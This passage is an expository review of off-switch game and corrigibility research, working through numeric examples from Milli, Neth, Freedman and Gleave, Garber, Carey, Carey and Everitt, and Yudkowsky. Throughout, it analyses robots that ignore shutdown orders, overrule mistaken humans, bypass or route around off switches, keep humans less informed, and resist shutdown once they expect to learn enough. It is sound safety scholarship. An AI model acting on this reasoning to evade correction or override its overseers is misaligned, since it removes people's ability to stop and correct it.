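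Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers are enough to determine the robot's choice only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the human's chance of a mistake does not depend on how much is at stake. Their conclusion that they had completely characterised the choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality is therefore too strong. The noisily rational human breaks the condition. For the second hotel robot and β = 5, the value of deferring calculated from the five numbers is 38.8, below the 40 from booking at once. The exact value is 40.2, so a robot following the rule would book when it should defer. The formula holds for any belief and any human if mistakes are weighted by value instead of counted, so that ε₊ is the share of G that she throws away and ε₋ is the share of L that she lets through.

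### Robots that hear an order and then decide

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that is free to disobey. In each round of their game, the human orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it thinks best. The reward from an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The robot learns about them from her orders, which may be mistaken.

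They compared such a robot with a blindly obedient one, which follows every order. They proved (Theorem 3) that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, her latest order is the best action under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so obeying is also best on average. If she is not, a robot that keeps learning will eventually know the weights well enough to choose better actions than the ones she orders.

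This looks harsher than the hotel example, where the first robot tolerated a 31% error rate, because the limit on ε falls as the robot learns. A robot that is free to ignore a refusal will still comply as long as ε is below min{G, L}/(G + L). As it learns more about what she wants, it becomes surer whether each action is good, so the smaller of G and L shrinks relative to their sum. The tolerated error rate shrinks with it, and eventually any mistakes will lead the robot to disobey some orders.

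Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions, ten features and a noisily rational human (β = 2), drawing the weights and features from standard normal distributions. Their robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explained the human's orders so far. It earned more than the obedient robot. As its advantage rose towards the maximum, its obedience fell until it followed her only when her order was the best one available. With a more erratic human, the robot had more to gain from disobedience in the long run, but it gained more slowly because each order gave it less information about the weights.

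They then gave the robot wrong models of the human. A wrong value of β made no difference to the robot that used the maximum likelihood estimate, because it scales all the estimated weights equally. It could mislead the supposedly optimal robot, which weighs her orders against a prior. Missing features did more harm. A robot unaware of some features she cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

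In an example from their paper, a missing feature leads the robot to disobey. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the other two actions beats the middle one unless all three tie, so a robot with this model will never follow an order to take the middle action. Suppose the middle action is to do nothing, and the human orders it because of something the robot's two features leave out. The robot can't make sense of her order and ignores it.

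Milli and colleagues proposed mixing the robot's policy with blind obedience. The robot either obeys unconditionally with a probability that falls to zero over time, or obeys for a fixed trial period. In their experiment, the trial lasted ten orders, during which the robot also tested its model. They had proved that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate follows a noisily rational human's first order whenever some set of weights could justify it. The robot therefore treats each trial order as if it were the first and checks whether it would have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and stays obedient. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

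The remedy works in a small simulation, against one type of error. During the trial, the robot obeys because its designers told it to, whereas the off-switch game was appealing because the robot would defer for its own reasons. Milli and colleagues recommended robots that err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough, and eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

### Why deferring differs from learning

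Neth uses the second hotel robot to quantify the difference between deferring to the human and learning from her. If ε is 2%, handing her the decision is worth 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the robot will book no matter what she says. Good's theorem on the value of information still holds, but the robot has no reason to defer.

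After she refuses, the robot uses Bayes' theorem to calculate that there is about an 84% chance she really doesn't want the hotel. It still overrules her and books, because she would gain 45 on average from a good hotel and lose only 5 from a bad one, so the expected value of booking is about 2.8.

Neth doubts that designers could make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology. His example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players routinely mislead each other. A robot that thought people never did so would be badly handicapped, and companies would be unlikely to deploy it for anything important.

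### Robots that refuse free information

Neth also questions whether a robot would always choose to listen. He thinks real AI systems may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem, and that designers might sometimes have good reasons to build systems that don't meet them.

One such reason is caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision theory in which an agent may give extra weight to its worst outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how such an agent can prefer not to learn something. It counts its worst outcome in full, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Somebody offers it a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 and a choice of two prize schemes:

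- Scheme A pays $1,000 on every ticket.
- Scheme B pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest.

The agent values A at 1,000 and B at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so it prefers A. If it learned that its ticket was one of the first eleven, it would value B at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and switch to B. If it learned that its ticket was one of the others, both schemes would pay the same. Learning about the ticket before choosing would therefore lead to the same payoffs as choosing B now, which the agent values less than A, so it prefers not to learn.

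*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) examines a similar problem that can arise for agents with imprecise beliefs, which work with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a robot can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 1 on tails, so the bet is worth 1. Somebody offers to tell it whether "the coin landed heads" has the same truth value as X, a claim about which the robot has no idea at all. If the answer is yes, heads is exactly as likely as X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the answer is no, heads is as likely as X is to be false, which has the same range. A robot that judges bets by the least favourable probability in its range will turn down the bet after either answer, so it does better by not asking.

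The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that even an agent that never makes a mistake can fail this condition, because it may think it could make one. He gives the example of a bettor who thinks two horses are equally likely to win. Each bet wins $1 or loses $2, so she should not bet. A free weather report would raise her probability for one horse to three in four, making a bet on it worth 25 cents. If we add self-doubt to his example, so that she thinks she has a probability q of misreading the report and backing the other horse, listening is worth 0.25 − 1.5q dollars, which is negative once q is above one in six. Neth thinks advanced AI systems will have such doubts, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

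These three arguments differ in how strongly they count against the off-switch game. Neth points out in a footnote that they apply only to a robot that makes its own decision after hearing the human's answer. If her answer takes effect automatically, the robot's updating doesn't matter. If the robot does decide afterwards, doubt about its own reasoning has the same effect as human error. The second hotel robot will prefer not to consult her if it expects to misread her answer more than 1.2% of the time.

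Caution and imprecise beliefs make a difference only if the human's answer can mislead the robot. If the human is rational, the robot learns from her answer whether the action is worse than doing nothing. One of its two options is then at least as good as the other in every case that remains possible, so its attitude to risk and the vagueness of its probabilities don't matter. In the lottery and coin examples, however, the information doesn't settle which option is better.

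Caution may matter little even when the human errs. Suppose the robot squares probabilities as above and, for simplicity, assigns one value to a good hotel and another to a bad one. The first robot's tolerance for error rises from 31% to about 33%, and the second's from 1.2% to about 1.3%. Of Neth's objections, the misleading answer does the most damage to the theorem.

### Should a robot overrule a mistaken human?

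A defender of the off-switch game can accept all this and still say that the robot is behaving well. If the human is likely to be wrong and the robot right, as when a toddler gives orders to a self-driving car, she is better off by her own standards when the robot ignores her. Milli and colleagues make this case when they write that a blindly obedient robot has no chance of surpassing human performance.

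Neth grants that such a robot acts rationally, and that its reasoning looks acceptable from the outside if its prior is reasonable. If the prior is strange, the same reasoning can look terrible. The off-switch game was supposed to help because people find it hard to write down a reward function that captures what they want, but they will presumably find it just as hard to write down the right prior over what they want. A wrong prior wouldn't matter much if the human were rational. Once she can err, whether the robot lets her switch it off depends on the prior, so the designers must again specify something correctly in advance.

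Neth adds a higher-stakes example from Russell, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is quite confident that people would accept this, and it thinks it might misunderstand them if it asked, so it goes ahead without asking. Neth argues that a single case like this could be catastrophic if the change is irreversible, and that there is no good reason to expect such cases to be rare, because people often send misleading signals about what they want.

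His answer refutes the claim that uncertainty makes the prior unimportant. The limit on ε depends on G and L, which are the robot's own estimates. Suppose that hotels are really worth between −40 and 60 to the human, that she errs 5% of the time, and that the robot wrongly believes the range is −10 to 90. Deferring to her would yield 16.7 on average. But the robot calculates that she is too unreliable to ask, so it books at once, expecting an average of 40 and getting 10.

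## Change the structure of the game: more rounds, costly questions, private information

The third check keeps both players as ideal as possible and changes the game they play. *The Off-Switch Game* has one round, no penalty for asking the human, and a human who knows what the action is worth. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in the LessWrong post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, added rounds and then a penalty for asking. They argued from small examples rather than theorems. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each player information that the other lacks and proved theorems about the resulting game.

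### More rounds

Freedman and Gleave first gave the robot more freedom. In each round it can take action a, take action b, or do nothing while staying on. The human can tell it to shut off but can't force it to.

They then ran the game for 100 rounds. Action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1 each time the robot takes it, but the robot doesn't know these values. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing, but it has 99 rounds left and hasn't asked about b. So it ignores the order, sits out the rest of the round and proposes b in the next one. Suppose it thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Staying on is then worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, compared with 0 for shutting off, because the robot will take b 99 times if the human approves and loses nothing if the human refuses.

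The problem arises partly because the human can't reject a without also telling the robot to shut off. (If the shut-off order were binding, a farsighted human would approve a, losing 1 in the first round to gain 99 from b in the later rounds.) Freedman and Gleave therefore gave her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human now says "wait" if b is worth trying. If she says "shut off", the robot can infer that nothing it might still propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on.

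This repair works only if she never confuses the two answers. Suppose she is reliable except that, one time in a hundred, she says "shut off" when she means "wait". After a shutdown order, the robot still gives b about a 1% chance of being good, so staying on to ask is worth about 0.98, and it stays on. The first hotel robot tolerated a fairly high error rate in the one-round game, but in the long game even a tiny rate of this error keeps the robot on if plenty of rounds are left and asking again carries no penalty.

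### Long plans

Freedman and Gleave also let the robot propose a whole plan, which specifies what it will do after each answer the human might give, so one proposal can cover the entire game. But the human has to judge the plan as a whole, and a plan that asks a yes-or-no question in each of ten rounds has 1,024 possible sequences of answers. Freedman and Gleave expected her to make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions.

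Even a small error rate per step adds up over a long plan. The second hotel robot stopped deferring once the human's error rate passed about 1.2%. Suppose she judges each step of a plan correctly 99.9% of the time, and misjudges the plan if she misjudges any step. A robot with the same tolerance would stop asking her about plans of more than 12 steps.

As a workaround, Freedman and Gleave suggested that the human approve only plans in which the AI asks her before every small action. She can check that a plan does this without working out all its consequences, and the small actions should be easier to judge. A commenter on the post doubted that people can safely judge small actions, since they would not understand the effects of individual bits that a capable AI asked to send over an internet connection. Freedman shared the worry and added that the choice of scale is arbitrary. In the original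 paper on assistance games, making paperclips is a single action, but a modeller could equally choose building a paperclip factory or bending one piece of wire.

### Costly questions

Asking before every small action also takes up a lot of the human's time. She has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the robot waits. If each question lowers the payoff by c, whatever she answers, the deference incentive falls from Δ to Δ − c, so the robot gains from deferring only if c is less than Δ.

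The first hotel robot, which thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60, has a Δ of 8. The second robot is more confident and has a Δ of only 0.5. If a question costs 1, the first robot gains 7 by asking. The second would lose 0.5, so it books at once. The third robot was indifferent about asking, so any cost makes it book without asking her.

If asking a question lowers the payoff by a fixed amount, this mostly removes deference over small matters, because Δ grows with the stakes. If the second robot's payoffs were all a thousand times larger, its Δ would be 500, and losing 1 by asking would hardly matter. The loss from delay, however, may grow with the stakes. If waiting for an answer loses 2% of what booking at once is worth, the second robot loses 0.8 by waiting and gains 0.5. Both amounts grow in proportion to the stakes, so it books at once however large the stakes are.

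The cost of questions also weakens the remedy for long plans. If the first robot's decision is split into ten separate decisions, each worth between −4 and 6, Δ is 0.8 for each. A question that costs 1 is then not worth asking, although it would have been for the single large decision. The robot therefore has the least reason to ask the small questions that the human can answer reliably.

Freedman and Gleave described a household assistant that always checks with its owner before acting, even to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything she disliked, but it would be practically useless. They were unsure whether to call a robot corrigible if it asks only when the answer is worth the trouble. Such a robot sometimes acts without asking, which counts as incorrigible in the original game, but it still values her answers and shuts off if she explicitly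 tells it to.

### When each player knows something the other doesn't

Garber and colleagues returned to a single round with no penalty for deferring to the human. Nature draws a state of the world, and each player sees a different part of it. The robot has its usual three moves. If it defers, the human decides based on what she has seen and the fact that the robot deferred.

The human is still rational: she makes the best decision her information allows. Theorem 1 also assumes that she always knows whether the action is good or bad. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption, so their results are consistent with the theorem and show how much it depends on her knowledge.

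Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot writes code to delete the files. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the robot knows which it has written. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

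| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

The robot can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only with modern code. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which is worth 5/2 on average. Together these give (1 + 5/2)/2 = 7/4, the most that any pair of strategies can achieve. With the human replying as well as she can, the four best rules for the robot are:

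| With legacy code | With modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | Defer | 7/4 |
| Switch off | Defer | 5/4 |
| Defer | Defer | 1 |
| Defer | Run at once or switch off | 3/4 |

So the best joint strategy has the robot bypass a perfectly rational human half the time. If it always asked, her error rate on legacy code would be 100%, even though she reasons correctly. She would refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and approve it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. The robot can work this out. Given those answers, asking about legacy code is worth −0.5 and running it is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5.

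### When deference survives

Garber and colleagues extended the original result by proving that the robot can always defer in optimal play if its observations are redundant, meaning that they carry no information about the state beyond what the human's observations carry. For example, if the human knew both the operating system and the type of code, the robot could leave every decision to her even if neither of them knew whether the files had a backup.

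The proposition also holds with the players reversed, so if the human's observations are redundant, the robot never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues point out that a powerful AI might well see more of its environment than people do, because it computes faster and has more sensors. A robot with useful private information doesn't meet the condition that guarantees deference, and such robots are the main reason to worry about shutdown.

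Communication can restore the condition. If the robot can tell the human what kind of code it has, she can approve exactly the right combinations, and always deferring yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But if she can tell the robot which version she has, the robot can also get 2 by deciding everything itself. Since the payoffs are equal, a designer who wants the robot to defer has to choose the first arrangement.

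### Why more information can mean less deference

These extreme cases suggest that the robot should defer more as the human learns more or as the robot learns less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both. In the first, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the robot has written code of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
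| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. The robot's best policy is then to ask about both types of code, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she also approves on 1.1, where type B is worth 3 but type A is worth −2. The robot now does better to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. If it kept asking about both types, the payoff would be 7/6. The human's better information raises the payoff under either policy, but she gets the full benefit only if the robot asks her less.

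In the second counterexample, worked out in the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code and sometimes introduces new ones. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert. The robot sees how many bugs there are:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

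If the robot can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it fixes them without asking when there are many, because either kind of programmer benefits. Otherwise it defers by asking, and the novice approves while the expert refuses. The payoff is 11/6. If the robot can't tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to fix the bugs without asking in both cases and ask only when there are few. The payoff falls to 5/3, and the robot asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds. Taking away information about the code therefore makes the robot defer less, whereas widening its uncertainty around the same average in the off-switch game raised its incentive to defer.

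In both examples, changing the players' information changes which combinations of circumstances they can tell apart. The best joint strategy takes the action in the most valuable set of circumstances they can single out, and doing so may require the robot to ask more or less often. Garber and colleagues also describe deferring as a signal. If the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

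Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues state that giving the robot one extra message to send can make it defer less. The example printed with their proof ends in a tie, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie in the intended direction. Restricting what the human can tell the robot can also make it defer less. In another of their examples, the robot defers 40% of the time if she can send it a single yes-or-no signal and 20% if she can't.

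The problem remains with a simpler-minded human. Garber and colleagues considered one who ignores what the robot's question might reveal and decides from her own observation alone. The examples with operating systems and bugs come out as before. In another example, giving her more detailed information lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. With the vaguer information, she approves a mixed group of proposals, and the robot switches itself off whenever it sees that the action might be one of the bad ones. With the details, she refuses some of these proposals because they look bad on average, not realising that the robot would ask only about the good ones. So the robot would have a reason to keep her less informed. If the human takes the robot's strategy into account, extra information can never lower the best achievable payoff.

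Most of these propositions show only that a game with the surprising property exists. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice. They also prove that finding the best joint strategy is NP-hard, so real players may often miss it. The examples refute the general rule that informing the human, or keeping the robot ignorant, makes the robot defer more, but they don't show that the opposite rule holds.

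### Deferring and benefiting the human

In the file-deletion game, the robot that bypasses the human serves her better than the one that always asks, by 3/4 on average. If the robot is meant to help her, it is odd to call this a failure. It is also odd to call it a failure when a robot skips a question that isn't worth asking.

Garber and colleagues reply first that it helps to understand what makes an AI avoid shutdown whether or not shutdown is good. That is a fair reason to study the game, but it doesn't make the result a warning. Their second, stronger reply is that the payoffs the players act to maximise may leave out some of what the human cares about, because most ways of writing down payoffs can't express every human preference. A designer might therefore accept a lower payoff from a robot that asks more often.

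We can quantify that choice in the file-deletion game. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 wipes the disk, for a payoff of −100. The human knows this, but the robot still thinks the payoff is −1. It runs legacy code without asking, and the expected payoff is (3 − 100 + 5)/4 = −23, even if she answers perfectly whenever it does ask. If it always asked, she would refuse on both versions and the payoff would be 0. Always asking therefore lowers the expected payoff by 3/4 if the robot's figures are right and raises it by 23 if they are wrong in this way, so it is the better policy if the chance of such an error is above about 3%. The robot won't adopt this policy by itself, because it treats its own figures as correct.

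Gleave drew a similar distinction in a comment under the post. He described assistance games as being about maximising human reward, and corrigibility as being about never doing the wrong thing, even when the robot's model is mistaken. He thought that a practical system needs some of both and that nobody had a good theory of how to combine them. He would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, over a strictly corrigible one.

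### Degrees of corrigibility

Freedman and Gleave's conclusion was milder than their title. They thought that small, reasonable changes to the game had broken strict corrigibility, so nobody should assume that a proof in an abstract model will carry over to a real system. But their robots mostly failed by pausing, waiting for more information or falling back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to carry out an action that the human had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and asked whether researchers could define a "sufficiently corrigible" region and bound the chance of catastrophe within it.

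Several commenters had doubts. One did not think that slightly modified assistance games belong to any nearly corrigible class. This commenter argued that assistance games let people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective but not the deeper assumptions behind those beliefs, and that patching the games may be the wrong way to fix this. The same commenter thought the human's irrationality matters less than the robot's model of it, since a robot that knows exactly how she errs can still learn from her. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, who had written about the benefits of assistance games, said that their optimal policies would tend to avoid shutdown anyway, as would those of systems that learn a reward first and then maximise it.

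Freedman replied that she had meant only that some of the failures, such as a robot idling when it should shut off, might belong to a coherent and fairly safe class of behaviour. She was not calling assistance games nearly corrigible in general.

That narrower claim is plausible for the robot in the 100-round game, although it idles partly because nobody can force it off. If it expected someone to unplug it after it ignored an order, it could gain up to 49.5 by guarding the plug. The robot in the file-deletion game doesn't fit the class. It runs legacy code before the human can refuse, so its reluctance to carry out rejected proposals doesn't protect her.

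## Ask whether the model contains the failure it is meant to guard against

The fourth check is to identify the danger that motivated the work and ask whether it can happen in the model. If it can't, a proof about the model gives no assurance against that danger. People fit off switches in case they have built something badly, but the robot in the off-switch game has the right beliefs. In the original file-deletion game, which did not include the wiped disk, the robot has the right payoffs.

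### A robot with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) adds the danger to the game by allowing the robot to have the wrong formula for the human's reward. It builds on the setting of Milli and colleagues, in which the robot is free to disobey and normally lacks only the numbers in the formula.

The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot has a 90% chance of having the right formula. Otherwise, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that its formula may be wrong, which Carey (2017) states explicitly in the preprint of the same paper.

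| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, real value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty robot's value | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. If θ is 1, she loses 50. The sign error and the bad value of θ coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she can't make up for this loss in the other cases. If she always orders the better action, those cases contribute 1.45, and the total expected payoff is −1.05. Without the sign error it would be 1.5.

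Carey then added an off switch. Once the robot has started the risky action, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. If the robot decides whether to obey, the switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot still compares 0 with 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is very uncertain about the risky action's value, which it thinks is equally likely to be 2 or 54. But both numbers are positive, like all the values from 10 to 110 that the hotel robot considered for the booking. According to the faulty robot's formula, she would have no reason to stop the action at either value of θ, so the robot can only interpret her order as a slip, and Carey's robot does allow for occasional slips. The order is strong evidence that the formula is wrong, but the robot can't draw that conclusion because none of its hypotheses allow for a wrong formula.

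The 10% figure is an assumption, so the example doesn't show how often such errors occur. With these payoffs, the human is better off without the robot if the chance of a sign error exceeds about 6%. Carey chose a sign error because it is simple, and noted that a wrong prior could cause the same problem.

Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys while it tests its model of the human. Carey described a fault that would pass the test. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. During the trial, the robot sees the human choose "the action" every time, as it predicted, and concludes that its model is accurate. After the trial, it performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

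Carey argued that the theorem's protection is assured only if the robot is uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable, so engineers would rely on approximations, which would also need to be right. He thought the Berkeley theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button" until both conditions were met.

### A switch that the robot does not control

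The obvious repair is to hard-code the robot to shut down on command and let it reason as before about everything else. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. A correct robot takes the safe action, for a payoff of 1, and the human shuts down a faulty one, for a payoff of 0. Carey gives the expected payoff of this simple strategy as 0.9. The human can get 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and stopping the robot only when θ is 1.

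This stops working if the robot can avoid the switch. Carey added a second route to the risky outcome, where nobody can stop the robot. The faulty robot takes it, because passing the switch would mean a small chance of losing 2 or 54 to a mistaken order, and the game is worth −1.05 again. The correct robot prefers to pass the switch, because its order to take the risky action may have been a mistake. A second order could then prevent a loss of 50, while a mistaken shutdown would lose only 2. The human can therefore switch off only the correct robot, which needs the switch much less than the faulty one.

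Carey tried the standard patches. A reward of 100 for shutting down makes both robots seek shutdown, so the game is worth 0. He also tried a simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference, which gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on once it has reached the switch. The outcome then depends on tiny differences in reward. If going round the switch lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, the faulty robot passes it and she can stop it. If going round raises the reward by 0.01, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's hardware, it goes round, and she again expects a loss. Designers could try to cancel that difference too, but an exactly indifferent robot has no definite choice. A rule that it must defer in every tie would make it defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

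He concluded that the off switch should depend on as little as possible. A small module, simple enough for engineers to verify its code rigorously, should watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are badly wrong. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's work, likewise called for further safeguards even if a system learns its utility function.

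Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but he didn't describe one. The hard-coded switch provides the override. Designing the incentives is the original shutdown problem again, except that the solution must also work for a robot whose objective is wrong.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reported that no algorithm yet gave a system the incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. They did work out a set of conditions under which shutdown protects the human:

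- The robot is obedient: it shuts down, along with any sub-agents it has made, whenever she asks.
- She is vigilant: she asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect stopping to be better than continuing. The robot must leave her able to do this.
- The robot is cautious: the expected payoff from shutting it down is never below 0. Otherwise it could make itself so indispensable that she wouldn't dare.

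They proved that a robot meeting these conditions never gives her a negative expected payoff. Whenever stopping is better, she asks the robot to stop and it does. In all other cases continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is worth at least 0 on average. The proof doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs, so a sign error in them can't invalidate it. But it only describes how the robot must behave, not how to build one that does. The faulty robot that bypasses the switch fails the first condition.

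### Fully updated deference

Carey's faulty robot starts out wrong. Yudkowsky raised a related objection about a robot that starts out uncertain and learns, in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital.

The robot considers three possible objectives, and no outcome is close to the best for all three. It believes that people know the true objective and would pursue it fairly well without the robot. It starts by pursuing the first objective, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and infers that the true objective is either the second or the third, with equal probability.

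Arbital gives this in symbols, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose pursuing the true objective is worth 10 if the robot does it and 6 if people do it. Suppose also that pursuing a wrong objective is worth 0, and a compromise between two objectives scores 5 on each.

| Robot's plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the first objective | 0 |
| Switch to the second or the third | 5 |
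| Compromise between them | 5 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which objective is true, then pursue it | up to 10 |

Without the last row, the robot shuts down, even though it is better than people at pursuing any particular objective. The case for shutting down gets stronger as the number of candidate objectives grows. If ten were equally likely, a guess would be worth 1, while people would still achieve 6. If the robot can identify the true objective with probability q, the last plan is worth 10q, so it beats shutting down when q is above 60%.

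The Berkeley group had warned about other sources of information, and Yudkowsky's argument generalizes the warning. If the robot can foresee that it will learn enough to do without people, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, so it may start resisting while it is still very uncertain.

Learning also removes the robot's incentive to defer in the single-round game. Suppose the robot with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, which deferred to the noisily rational human, reads fifteen reviews, each as noisy as its initial belief. Its standard deviation falls to 5. If its mean stays at 10, it now has the same belief as the more certain robot and, like that robot, would not defer to her.

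A LessWrong post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, makes the same point about caution in general. A robot behaves cautiously only while it expects its beliefs to change. After that it acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible.

Arbital argues that preventing the robot from learning the true objective would also remove its reason to defer. The robot defers because it thinks people act differently depending on which objective is true, and if they do, it can learn the objective by watching them. If people would act the same way whatever the objective, and their actions would serve every candidate objective fairly well, the robot can probably find something that serves all the candidates better. If human behaviour has no connection with the true objective, the robot has no reason to defer.

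### Indifference and refusal

By Corollary 1, a robot that is certain resists shutdown only if the human might make a mistake. If she is rational, the robot is indifferent about asking her, and a tie-breaking rule is enough to make it ask. The objection is often summarized without this condition, as the claim that a robot resists shutdown once it is certain.

A wrong objective can turn that indifference into a refusal to defer. Suppose a robot is certain that a hotel is worth 30 to the human, but it is really worth −20, so she rightly rejects it. The robot can explain her rejection only as a mistake. If it estimates her error rate from experience, each correct rejection raises the estimate, and the robot comes to see her as unreliable even if she is perfectly rational, as the theorem assumes.

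The same distinction shows that the example with three objectives is missing the programmers' reason for going to the switch. If they are rational and know what the robot will do next, they will leave it running whenever it would go on to achieve 10, since they can achieve only 6 themselves. Pressing the switch would then show that leaving the robot on is worse than shutting it down, and a robot that believed this would comply. So avoiding shutdown is the best plan only if the robot thinks the programmers may be mistaken, or that they merely want it to drop the first objective. The robot in the 100-round game made the second inference, because the human had no other way to say no.

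### If the robot has learned the right objective

A robot that has learned exactly what the human wants overrules her only when she is about to make herself worse off by her own standards. Defenders of uncertain objectives can say that this is harmless, and a commenter on the LessWrong post accepted the result, calling such a system "aligned but not corrigible". Arbital grants much the same, saying that if designers had a prior that reliably led to the true human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. The AI would learn from true facts when to be careful. For instance, it might learn that the universe is fragile and that it should wait another month before trying anything large.

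Whether ending deference is harmless depends on what the objective includes. Carey and Everitt call a robot "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not she asks. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says, but still counts as shutdown aligned because it has worked out what she values and stops when it should. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even a correctly specified concern for human welfare would rule out destroying people but not managing them so that they never use their veto. If people value being in control for its own sake, the objective has to include that too.

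Clark also states a condition that the objection often leaves out. A robot treats human oversight purely as a hindrance only if it expects that people won't correct either its goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. So a robot that has finished learning about its objective may still have reasons to defer, such as when the human knows about construction work that it doesn't. Those reasons weaken as the robot comes to know more about the world than she does.

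The harder problem is learning the right objective. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, divides this task into two steps. The first is to learn about the world, including what people do and say. A capable robot will do this whatever its goal, if only to deceive people better. The second is to apply a rule that picks out human values from everything the robot knows. The designers have to supply that rule. If it is wrong, the robot can't discover the error by collecting more facts, because the rule determines what those facts show about human values.

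For example, suppose a robot watches a woman decline nine of ten hotels, and it starts out thinking she is equally likely to like or dislike hotels. If its designers have told it that she chooses in line with her wishes 90% of the time, it concludes that she dislikes hotels, at odds of about 43 million to one. If they have told it that she chooses against her wishes 90% of the time, it concludes that she likes them, at the same odds. No designer would make so crude a mistake, but people often act against their own wishes, and a model of human error has to identify when they do. The blogger Scott Alexander described a day when he wrote and rewrote an article several times, and asked whether his behaviour revealed a preference for writing and deleting articles while frowning.

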